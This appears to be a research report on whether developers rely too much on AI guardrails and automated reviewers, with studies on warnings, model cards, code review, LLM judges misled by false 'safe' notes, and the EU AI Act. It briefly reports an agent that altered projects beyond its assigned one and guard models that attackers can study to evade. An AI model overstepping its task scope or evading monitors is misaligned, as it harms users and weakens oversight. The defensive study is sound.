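A larger experiment tested programming libraries together with their documentation. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues gave 256 Python developers short encryption tasks and one of five libraries. Keyczar's designers had made it simple, but its documentation was poor, and most developers who used it couldn't finish. The odds of a working solution were only about a tenth of those with PyCrypto, a popular and more complicated library. Of the 23 Keyczar solutions that did work, 18 were secure, because the library made most of the security choices itself.

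When developers pasted in code, the odds of a working solution were about three times as high. Whether the solution was also secure depended on the example they copied. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an outdated encryption method, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers with insecure code as their source. The first search results for PyCrypto also used DES. The first results for M2Crypto, another complicated library, used a stronger method, and no M2Crypto users chose a weak one.

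Developers don't always keep the safe parts of a good example. The documentation for the cryptography.io library showed how to turn a password into a key with a random salt, a value that makes passwords harder to crack in bulk. It didn't explain why the salt had to be random, and users of this library chose a fixed salt more often than users of the other libraries did. A short comment beside the salt in the example might have prevented this, though the experiment didn't test one.

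In 78 of the 396 working solutions (19.7%), the developer believed the code was secure when it wasn't. Such a developer has little reason to check further. The experiment can't show how much of this was due to documentation, because the libraries also differed in design.

### Warnings while the code runs

In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) changed PyCrypto to print a warning when a program used certain weak methods. The warning identified the problem and the line of code, described the risk, offered replacement code and explained how to turn the warning off. Fifty-three Python developers completed two encryption tasks with either this version or the original.

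Developers made the code secure in 8 of the 11 cases where a warning appeared, compared with 1 of 22 similar cases in the group without warnings. Across all tasks, 50.7% of solutions were secure with the changed library and 26.9% with the original. The warnings appeared in only half of the insecure cases, so the improvement might have been larger if they had covered every mistake.

Of the people who started with the changed library, 78% gave up before the end, compared with 55% of those who started with the original, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Only five of those who left had seen a warning. Even if all five had kept their insecure code, developers would have fixed the problem in 8 of the 16 cases with a warning, still far more often than in the other group.

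Warnings had mixed effects on how accurately developers judged the security of their own work. In the encryption task, everyone who saw a warning judged their final solution correctly, compared with 66% in similar cases without warnings. In the key storage task, people with the original library judged their solutions more accurately.

Gorski and colleagues measured only developers' first reactions, so their results don't show whether developers would ignore the warning after seeing it many times, as many people do with permission prompts. The warnings also had no false alarms, since a weak encryption method is weak in any program. The message "this verdict may be wrong" would be true after every guardrail call, but showing it every time would soon make it useless.

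Some mistakes in guardrail code are as clear-cut as using a weak encryption method. A program may read the harassment score for an image, which OpenAI's filter always sets to zero, or ignore an error saying that the check didn't run. It may compare scores with a threshold that the developer tested on an earlier version of the model. The vendor's library could detect each of these mistakes and print a warning with corrected code during development. The wording would need testing with developers. *Listen to Developers* (2020) points out that earlier security warnings for programmers drew on research about ordinary computer users and on experts' opinions.

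### Model cards

An integrator who downloads an open guard will usually find its documentation in a model card, which describes the model's purpose, training, test results and limitations. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used keywords to identify the sections in 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The rates were higher among the 100 most downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

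More recent counts use different samples and definitions, so they don't show a clear trend. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% of models on the site have a card, and half of the cards are shorter than about 240 words. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that about 65% covered safety testing, often superficially. An integrator can read a card's limitations section and still not learn how many harmful messages a guard misses.

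Software can change what a model card includes. Liang and colleagues found sections on environmental impact in only 639 cards, and model-building tools had written 542 of those automatically. A tool that tests a guard could add the guard's error rates in the same way. Researchers are also working on cards written by language models, and *MetaGAI* (2026) is a benchmark for judging them. These cards may be more complete, but someone still has to measure a guard's miss rate before a language model can include it.

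There is less evidence about readers. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models. The other 26 did no better than similar models without new cards, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that popular models in a sample of 66,909 had longer cards and more code examples, but popular models may have authors who put more work into everything.

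Downloads show that people chose a model, but they don't show whether anyone read about its limitations or tested it. A detailed model card could even reduce checking if it made the model look more trustworthy. *MetaGAI* cites research in which interactive cards helped people understand a model's behaviour. That is closer to what an integrator needs, but an integrator who understands a limitation may still not test for it.

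### Which form has the best evidence

The evidence is most direct for warnings in the tool, because Gorski and colleagues compared the same library with and without them. The effect was large, but the study covered 33 cases and one session per person.

Safer code samples come second. Two experiments and the analysis of Android apps show that developers copy examples, including bad ones. Samples therefore clearly matter, but these studies don't show how much a safer one would help, because none of them changed only the sample and kept everything else the same.

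The evidence is weakest for caveats in a guide. None of these studies tested a caveat on its own, and some programmers copied code they knew to be unsafe. In Kunar and Watson's mammogram experiments, a forceful warning reduced overreliance and a milder one didn't, so a caveat that developers can't easily overlook might help.

A vendor might still start with the code samples, which take little work to change and don't interrupt anyone. OpenAI's samples could print the category scores beside the flag and send flagged messages to a review queue. But if a sample set a threshold of 0.5, developers would probably copy it into many products it didn't suit. A safer sample would leave the threshold blank and stop running until the developer chose one.

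### What a useful guardrail document would state

The table shows what a vendor could publish for one category, with invented entries for a filter that looks for threats:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Shipped threshold | Flags a message at a score of 0.42 or higher |
| Errors at that threshold | Missed 62 of 500 threats and flagged 110 of 10,000 harmless messages |
| Test population | Chat messages from adults on a gaming forum |
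| Languages | Separate counts for English, Spanish and German, with no tests in other languages |
| Date and version | May 2026, version 3.1 |
| Known gaps | Doesn't check images, and often flags history questions and refusals |
| Testing on your own data | A script that counts misses and false alarms in a file of labelled messages |

With these counts, the integrator can estimate how often a flag will be right in her own app. If *b* is the share of her messages that are threats, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

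$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

Here *m* is 12.4% and *f* is 1.1%. If one message in a thousand is a threat, about 7% of flags will be correct. The counts also show how uncertain the rates are, since 62 misses out of 500 are consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 10% to 15%. The line on the test population gives her a reason to doubt the estimate, because schoolchildren may word threats differently from adults on a gaming forum.

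Microsoft publishes no general accuracy figure because accuracy varies between customers. This is a good argument against a single overall percentage, but a weaker one against publishing error counts with a description of the test.

The script may be the most useful item, because developers seem more likely to run code they can copy than to follow a paragraph of advice. It should report misses and false alarms separately, and omit the miss rate when the file contains only a few harmful messages.

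Some categories are almost impossible for a developer to test herself. She can't reasonably collect sexual content involving children, and OpenAI forbids developers to submit known child sexual abuse material. She has to depend on the vendor's figures, so the vendor has the most reason to publish error rates for these categories.

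## Do developers in fact skip their own checks when a guardrail is present?

Some developers who use coding agents say they check less when other safeguards are in place. Records of what developers do are mixed. At one company, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as automated review spread, but in open-source projects, people reviewed more after the projects adopted an AI reviewer. There seems to be no direct evidence either way for developers who integrate content filters.

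To show that a guardrail causes developers to skip their own checks, a study would have to compare similar developers with and without the guardrail. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers measured what people did at permission prompts but did not make this comparison.

### What developers say about their own checks

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. The questions about permission requests went to 107 of the 115, who could choose several answers:

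| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They are more likely to grant permission when safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |
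| They are more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |

The last two rows come closest to answering the question, but a developer who grants permission more readily hasn't necessarily skipped a check. They may have read the full request and approved it because a sandbox limits the damage. However, three of the interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment.

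Skipping checks can be sensible if the agent runs in a sandbox that confines the harm. But a sandbox doesn't show whether the agent is doing the right job. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others.

People may also misjudge how carefully they check. In the survey, 75 of the 107 respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read the requests carefully. So at least 24 said they pay close attention but didn't say they read carefully. Some of them may skim well enough to spot a dangerous command, but the survey can't show how many.

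The study also cannot show whether the same people would check more without a safeguard. Those who had become less careful may have been tired, or may have learned which requests are harmless. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented.

An eye-tracking experiment gives another reason for caution about self-reports. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers reviewed code that the researchers had labelled as written by a language model. The label made them look at the code for longer but didn't make their reviews more thorough, and their behaviour differed from their stated intentions.

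### When an automated reviewer has already read the code

The best evidence that developers check differently comes from a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it flagged and searched less elsewhere. They found more low-severity problems than developers without one, but not more high-severity problems, and they saved no time.

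The automated review therefore changed where developers looked, much as computer aids do for people reading mammograms. Developers would be more likely to miss a fault in code that the review didn't mention.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records from a software company to study 802 developers. The company's technology chief had called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

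Workload could explain much of the fall in the share of pull requests reviewed by people, from 89% to 68%. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. If output doubled, people reviewed about 53% more pull requests than before (2 × 0.68 = 1.36, compared with 0.89). They may have skipped the rest because an AI had already reviewed them, or because they had no time.

It is also unclear whether skipping those reviews was a mistake. Developers didn't undo merged changes more often, and the rate of later fixes didn't change, so the automated reviews may have been an adequate replacement. But these measures include only faults that somebody noticed, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

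An automated reviewer seems to have given open-source maintainers more work. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI model that comments on pull requests, though a human maintainer still decides whether to accept each pull request. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that after their projects adopted it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and wrote about 14% more comments on each. If maintainers had left the work to the AI, one would expect both numbers to fall. However, maintainers may have spent the extra effort on the AI's suggestions, so more comments don't necessarily mean they read the code more closely.

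*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an earlier study at a company, found that the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after the company introduced a review bot, a difference that could be due to chance. One respondent feared that reviewers would assume the bot had caught everything. Reviewers left so few comments even before the bot that counting them was a poor way to find out whether this had happened.

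Developers can also hand over the writing of tests, which are a check on the code. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists 12 ways to rely too much on agents that write and run tests. An engineer might accept the results that an agent says a test should produce, or assume that the agent will ask for help when it needs it. In one invented example, an agent checks how a control system's inputs interact and reports no failures, but its evidence covers only single interactions. Another agent points out that an important scenario is untested. The list could help a team decide what to inspect, but Enoiu collected no data and says claims about overreliance remain interpretive without case studies.

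### Code that an AI has written

Developers might trust AI-written code for reasons similar to those that lead them to trust guardrails, and check it less. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same open-source projects. Among merged pull requests that a person had written with AI help, 79.0% had received no comment or review from any other person, compared with 19.8% of those written without AI.

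AI authorship alone can't explain this gap. When an agent submitted the work from its own account, only 83 of 4,751 merged pull requests (1.7%) had no human feedback. Part of the gap may come from how the study counted feedback. A developer's comments count as outside feedback when an agent submits the change she asked for, but not when she submits AI-assisted code under her own name. She may also have read the code closely before submitting it, which these records wouldn't show.

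Gao and colleagues suspect that people mostly use AI for easier tasks, which need less review, but they didn't test this.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used an overlapping collection of pull requests and found a much smaller difference. The first three percentages below are shares of all pull requests in projects that had both kinds, calculated from the published counts:

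| | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Reviewed by a person or an AI | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments that gave an AI agent instructions | 26% | 2% |

People helped review about the same share of AI-written and human-written code, but they worked alongside an AI reviewer more often when the code was AI-written. About a quarter of their comments on AI-written code told an agent what to do, such as fix a failed test. The rest weren't all careful criticism either, because the researchers counted short remarks such as "thanks" as human review.

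*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI research projects typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific developers may account for much of the gap in other studies. Human comments per thousand lines also fell on code with no sign of AI use, so reviewers may simply have been short of time.

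Other evidence suggests that people spend more effort on AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. They may have checked the AI's code more closely, or it may have needed more correction.

### When the reviewer is another model

When developers add a check behind a guardrail, it is now often another language model. *Trusting the Tool* found in experiments that false assurances that a safety check was present misled some models, while false alarms that a check was missing did not significantly reduce accuracy.

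Accuracy is an imperfect measure of deference, because a false alarm can't do much to a model that already calls nearly everything vulnerable. The researchers therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{assurance}} &= P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes}) \\
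\Delta_{\text{alarm}} &= P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes}) \\
A &= \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}
\end{aligned}$$

*A* is zero if a model follows both kinds of false note equally, and positive if it defers more to the clean result. The researchers devised this measure on four model configurations, then fixed their prediction and tested it on seven new models. False assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 percentage points on average. False alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6 points, even though these notes claimed the code was vulnerable. The average *A* was 16 points after rounding, and six of the seven models had a positive value.

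False assurances, unlike false alarms, seem not to have prompted the models to check the code. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually find the error but often hadn't checked for it.

A failure to look may not explain the whole difference, because finding a check that exists can be easier than establishing that there is none. Across 57 pairs of functions, the same model refuted every false alarm in 48 pairs, but every false assurance in only 36.

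Results also varied by model and sample. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and the assurances didn't mislead it at first. On a later set of functions, they lowered the share of flaws it found from 89% to 78%.

In an early test with deepseek-chat, hiding "safe" results from the second model had no effect on its accuracy when those results were false, and lowered the share of flaws it found by 10 points when they were true. The separate verification described earlier is a better option for integrators, though it requires a second call to the model.

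The notes in these experiments were artificial, and the models saw one short function at a time. An agent that can search a whole project and run its tests might rely on such notes less or find the errors in them more easily.

### What is known about integrators

No published study appears to have varied a guardrail's interface and measured how much checking developers did afterwards. No study seems to have examined application code to count how many products use a filter's scores and how many read only the flag, either. Researchers could do this count fairly easily, because public code that calls a moderation service shows which fields it reads.

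*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) comes somewhat closer to integrators' work. It draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models, only four of them software engineers. The interviews cover how people evaluate these products under commercial constraints, so they can help explain why testing is difficult, but they can't show whether a content filter leads anyone to test less.

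*Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025) reports that professionals who use language models at work are confused about who is responsible. It describes a broken chain of responsibility from the developer and the provider to the company that deploys the model and the person who uses it. A corporate lawyer said their company had no formal AI policy, which left staff in a "gray area". These professionals use AI products rather than build them, so integrators may see their own responsibility more clearly.

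Audits of finished products can reveal harmful output but not its cause. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) collected 786,036 apps from six stores for *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* and found that 15,996, about 2%, generated harmful content. Each of these apps might have had no filter, a filter that failed, or a developer who wanted the harmful content. To study overreliance, researchers would also need to know what the developers had tested.

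Some experts warn that guardrails create false confidence. In the undated opinion article *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski write that teams under time pressure often treat guardrails as their main protection rather than a backup. They give no figures, and they work for Luminos.AI, which may benefit if customers decide they need more than guardrails.

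Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, reports that some security experts feared companies would feel too safe using guard models that OpenAI had released for anyone to download, because attackers could study the models to find ways around them. Others thought the release would lead to stronger defences in the long run. This dispute is about how secure the models are, and has little to do with how they present their verdicts.

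### Other reasons for missing checks

An integrator who never samples passed messages might not have sampled any without a filter either. In the earlier example, she would have to read about 2,900 passed requests to have a 95% chance of finding a miss. At ten seconds each, that would take about eight hours, and she would have to do it again when the provider upgraded the model. She may know that the filter makes mistakes and still decide she can't spare the time.

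Deadlines can also lead developers to skip checks. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, describing a three-hour deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything." In their survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

Some developers may not know how to check. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agents' behaviour only partly or not at all, although 73% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. Skilled reviewers can struggle too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that code review is mentally demanding, and that the size of a change and how widely it is spread affect reviewers' workload and ability to find faults.

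Developers can also miss checks because nobody is assigned to do them. Gao and colleagues looked for rules on AI agents in documents from 145 open-source projects and found them in only 19. Without such rules, a reviewer may assume that the author has tested the code, while the author expects the reviewer to find any faults. Similarly, an integrator and a guardrail vendor could each assume that the other is doing the checks.

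These explanations call for different remedies. A warning about the filter's errors won't help a developer who has no time to act on it, and extra time won't help much if she thinks testing is someone else's job. If the guardrail itself is the cause, developers with the same skills, duties and deadline should check less with it than without it.

Researchers could test this by asking integrators to prepare the same app for release and randomly giving each one no filter, a filter that returns only a flag, or a filter that also returns scores and error rates. They could then record which tests each integrator ran and how many planted harmful messages each one found. Giving half of each group more time would show how much of any difference came from the deadline.

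## When may a guardrail's verdict replace a person's check?

It makes sense to drop a person's check when the harm it would still prevent costs less than the check itself. For a check on items that a guardrail has passed, the rule is

$$b \cdot m \cdot c \cdot H < R$$

Here *b* is the share of items that are harmful, *m* is the share of harmful items the guardrail misses, and *c* is the share of those misses the person would catch. *H* is the cost of one harmful item getting through, and *R* is the cost of reviewing one item. The left side is roughly the average harm one review prevents.

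Suppose 1% of messages in a game's chat are insulting, the filter misses 10% of them, and a moderator would catch 80% of those misses. Reading a message takes ten seconds, or about 8 cents at $30 an hour. If an insult that gets through costs $2 in complaints and lost players, each review prevents 0.16 cents of harm (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 × $2). The review costs about 50 times what it saves, so the company should drop it.

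Suppose a coding agent has access to a production database, one command in 1,000 would destroy data, the automatic reviewer misses 11% of these, and each loss costs $100,000. A developer paid $100 an hour who spends 30 seconds on every permission prompt costs 83 cents per command. If she catches 5% of the reviewer's misses, roughly the share in Anthropic's tester study, she prevents 55 cents of expected losses per command. A colleague at the same rate who spends two minutes on each command and catches half of the misses costs $3.33 and prevents $5.50. The company should therefore replace the quick approval with a careful one. If a backup cut the loss to $1,000, neither check would be worth its cost.

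The rule gives a bad answer if the integrator counts only her own company's losses. She pays for the reviews, but a pupil suffers when a message about self-harm gets past the homework app's filter. She also has to know *m* and *c*, which most integrators haven't measured.

### How aviation qualifies a tool

Aviation has a procedure for deciding when a software tool may replace a manual check. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts two industry standards as one way to meet the agency's rules: DO-178C for airborne software and DO-330 for the tools used to make and test it.

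Qualification is a formal process for showing that engineers can depend on a tool. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A compiler produces the program that runs on the aircraft, but it typically needs no qualification because engineers test that program anyway.

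How strict the qualification is depends partly on the software's level, from A to D, which reflects how severe the consequences of a failure would be. It also depends on what a fault in the tool could do. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives the resulting tool qualification levels, of which 1 is the strictest:

| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result also justifies dropping other steps | Tool could only miss an error |
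|---|---|---|---|
| A (most severe) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A level 1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a level 5 tool only 14. Level 5 requires no evidence about how the tool's makers built it, so a team can qualify a tool at that level as a black box.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that a tool faces stricter rules when its result also justifies dropping other steps, because aviation relies on several checks in a row to catch errors and such a tool removes a check that it doesn't perform itself. According to Pothon, the team using the tool states which steps the tool will replace, writes its requirements, installs it, and tests it in the environment where it will run. The tool's developer builds it and tests it against those requirements. The team must claim the tool's qualification again for each system.

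By analogy, the homework app's filter belongs in the last column if it replaces only a person's reading of messages. If the integrator also stops testing the chat model with harmful prompts because of the filter, it belongs in the middle column and needs stronger evidence. A guardrail that rewrites replies belongs in the first column because it could introduce its own errors.

The black-box approach would suit guardrails from outside vendors, because the integrator could test them against her own requirements. But "harmful" is much vaguer than a coding standard, and she would have to repeat her tests after each upgrade.

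### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also sets duties according to risk, but it regulates whole AI systems, not the tools that check them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as some that evaluate pupils. A homework app that only answers questions would probably not count as high-risk.

Providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must write instructions for the organisations that use them. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

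The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware of" automation bias. This wording doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch mistakes. A warning might satisfy it, but in Skitka and colleagues' experiment, warning students about automation bias didn't help them notice what the automated aid had missed.

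Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is considered disproportionate under the law.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that gives reviewers hundreds of cases and no time to read them would struggle to show that it supports them.

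None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), one reason was a delay in writing the technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then.

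Another provision of the Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans providers from releasing systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists runtime prompt guardrails among the possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. A provider that relies on a guardrail to comply therefore needs evidence of how well it works, and having a person nominally in charge won't be enough.

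### Putting an upper limit on missed attacks

An integrator can get such evidence by running a guardrail on attacks she has labelled. If it misses none of *n* attacks, she can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. With 50 attacks the limit is about 6%, and with 300 about 1%. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) applies this standard result to AI-generated engineering work.

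This limit holds only if she chose the guardrail before the test. If she tries ten versions and picks the one with the fewest misses, it may simply have been lucky. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, correct for this when the guardrail is a general-purpose language model and the versions are different instructions for it. Their basic procedure has four steps:

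1. A program writes several candidate instructions, using one set of labelled examples.
2. The team runs every candidate on a separate set of attacks and calculates an upper limit for its true miss rate. The calculation uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which works for any number of misses.
3. The team discards every candidate whose upper limit is above the miss rate it is willing to accept.
4. Of those left, it chooses the one that passes the most harmless messages.

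Because one of several candidates could pass by luck, the method divides the accepted chance of error among them. With ten candidates and an overall chance of 5%, each gets 0.5%. Suppose the team will accept a miss rate of 5% and tests with 300 attacks. A single candidate chosen in advance could miss up to eight attacks and still qualify, but if there were ten candidates, each could miss at most five.

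If no candidate qualifies, the procedure selects none, and the team has to keep its other checks or find a better guardrail. A second version rewrites the instructions based on the results and limits how much it learns from the held-out attacks, so the guarantee stays valid. In tests on four datasets of prompt injection and attempts to extract confidential information, the selected guardrails stayed within the target miss rate on new examples.

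The guarantee assumes that future attacks resemble the labelled ones. Attackers have good reason to break this assumption, because they keep looking for wording that gets through. The guarantee also covers only the model the team tested, so it no longer applies after an upgrade. While both conditions hold, the integrator can use the certified limit as *m* in the cost rule instead of guessing a value.

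### Judging a closed guardrail from outside

Some companies can't label their own traffic because privacy rules stop staff from reading it. Faulkner and colleagues developed CorrectGuard, their method for estimating whether a verdict is correct, partly for this situation. The most successful estimators used GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, with ten labelled examples from other datasets. The table gives averages over 13 datasets:

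| Guardrail | Harmful items missed | Verdicts that were correct | Estimator's judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 59% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 46% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 49% | 69% | 83% |

These averages include some failures. On 7 of the 13 datasets, the best estimator for Qwen3Guard did no better than assuming every verdict was correct. When Faulkner and colleagues allowed 15% of the selected verdicts to be wrong, instead of the earlier 10%, they could keep between 37.5% and 52% of all verdicts. The rest would still need another check.

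When a guardrail has only two possible verdicts, judging whether its verdict is correct is the same task as judging whether the message is harmful. An estimator that is right 84% of the time would therefore make a better guardrail than the one it is checking. If an integrator can run the estimator on every message, she should consider using its verdicts instead of the guardrail's. If it is too slow or expensive, she could run it on a sample to find out where the guardrail is weak.

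### Why no guardrail can be perfect for every policy

Better testing and better models can reduce a guardrail's errors, but for some policies no guardrail can avoid every error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves this for a model that can produce any finite text. It shows that a guard can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it.

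In the proof, a perfect guard exists exactly when an algorithm can decide the policy, because either one can serve as the other. If a guard made only a finite number of mistakes, an engineer could list them as exceptions and make it perfect. So where no algorithm can decide the policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes.

A guardrail can easily check whether text contains a banned phrase, but it can't always determine whether a program would ever delete customer data. A program could run a long calculation and delete the data only when it finishes, so the guardrail would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

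A monitor that watches the program run can stop the deletion when the program attempts it, without having to predict it, provided that the monitor sees every action and can block each one. For a coding agent, this is an argument for sandboxes and rules that block named actions, because they can be more exact than a reviewer judging a script in advance. But they don't help when each action looks ordinary and the harm lies in what the agent writes to a file.

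Amer and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't show how often guardrails make mistakes in practice. The infinitely many errors could all be on texts that nobody ever writes. If a model's replies have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, though it may be hard to find. An integrator therefore can't use the proof as evidence that her filter is poor or that a person would do better.

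Amer and colleagues also warn against relying on a low average error when some users are attackers. If *α* is the share of uses by an attacker, *σ* the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* the smallest loss such an output causes, the expected loss per use is at least *ασλ*. Suppose one use in 1,000 is an attack, 20% of attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs at least $10,000. The expected loss is then at least $2 per use, even if the guardrail almost never makes a mistake on ordinary traffic. They advise replacing a rule such as "never output this" with an error rate that the company will tolerate for a specified kind of traffic and attacker.

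### Must a person stay in the loop?

Amer and colleagues argue that no guardrail relieves people of responsibility. They want identifiable people to have the information, time and authority to challenge a guardrail's results, change its policy or suspend the system. Ghanem also reserves three functions for people: deciding what a system should do, being accountable for it, and stopping it as a last resort.

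Neither Ghanem nor Amer and colleagues want a person to approve everything. Amer's team considers an approval step on its own a token gesture. Ghanem would let machines work unsupervised where the evidence supports it, and cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Automated systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 security flaws the organisers had planted.

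Others stress that a reviewer may add little. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, complains in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, which supports this view. Tan objects that reviewing everything doesn't by itself create a record of what the reviewer checked or against which requirement.

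Tan proposes choosing a form of checking for each step of the work, and tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written design program went ahead without a person's approval after passing 23 automatic checks with fixed criteria. The calculated stresses also looked good, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough fell short of the standard set in advance, so Tan's procedure referred the decision to an engineer. This was a single demonstration, run by Tan, so it shows the approach is workable but not that it is safer.

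Both sides agree that people should set the rules and that routine approval often achieves little. The harder cases are those where a reviewer could catch a mistake but might not. The decision then depends on *c*, the share of the guardrail's misses that the reviewer would catch, which an integrator can measure.

A reviewer could easily overestimate *c*, the share of the guardrail's misses that she catches. Ghanem's method for measuring whether two checks fail together can reveal this error. Applied to a guardrail, it divides her miss rate on harmful items that the guardrail also missed by her miss rate on harmful items chosen independently of the guardrail. A ratio of 1 means their mistakes are unrelated. If she misses 60% of the items the guardrail missed but 20% of the independent items, the ratio is 3 and *c* is 40%, not the 80% that a general test of her skill would suggest.

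### Targeted review, random samples and planted cases

Instead of reading everything or nothing, an integrator can use targeted review and read only the items where a check is most likely to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the guardrail passed 98,110 requests, of which 100 were harmful. Suppose the 2,000 passed requests with the highest scores include 60 of the 100. If the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful requests she reads, reading these 2,000 is worthwhile once a miss costs more than about 42 times as much as a review. Reading the other 96,110 is worthwhile only once a miss costs more than about 3,000 times as much as a review.

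She can also choose to review high-stakes items, such as commands that touch production systems or can't be undone. But targeted review misses harmful requests that received low scores and looked unimportant, so she also needs to check a random sample of passed items.

Random samples can reveal kinds of abuse that nobody thought to test for and show a large change after an upgrade. They are much less useful for proving that a guardrail works, because harmful requests are rare among those it passes. The integrator can start sampling before launch if the tool has a feature like Bedrock's detect mode.

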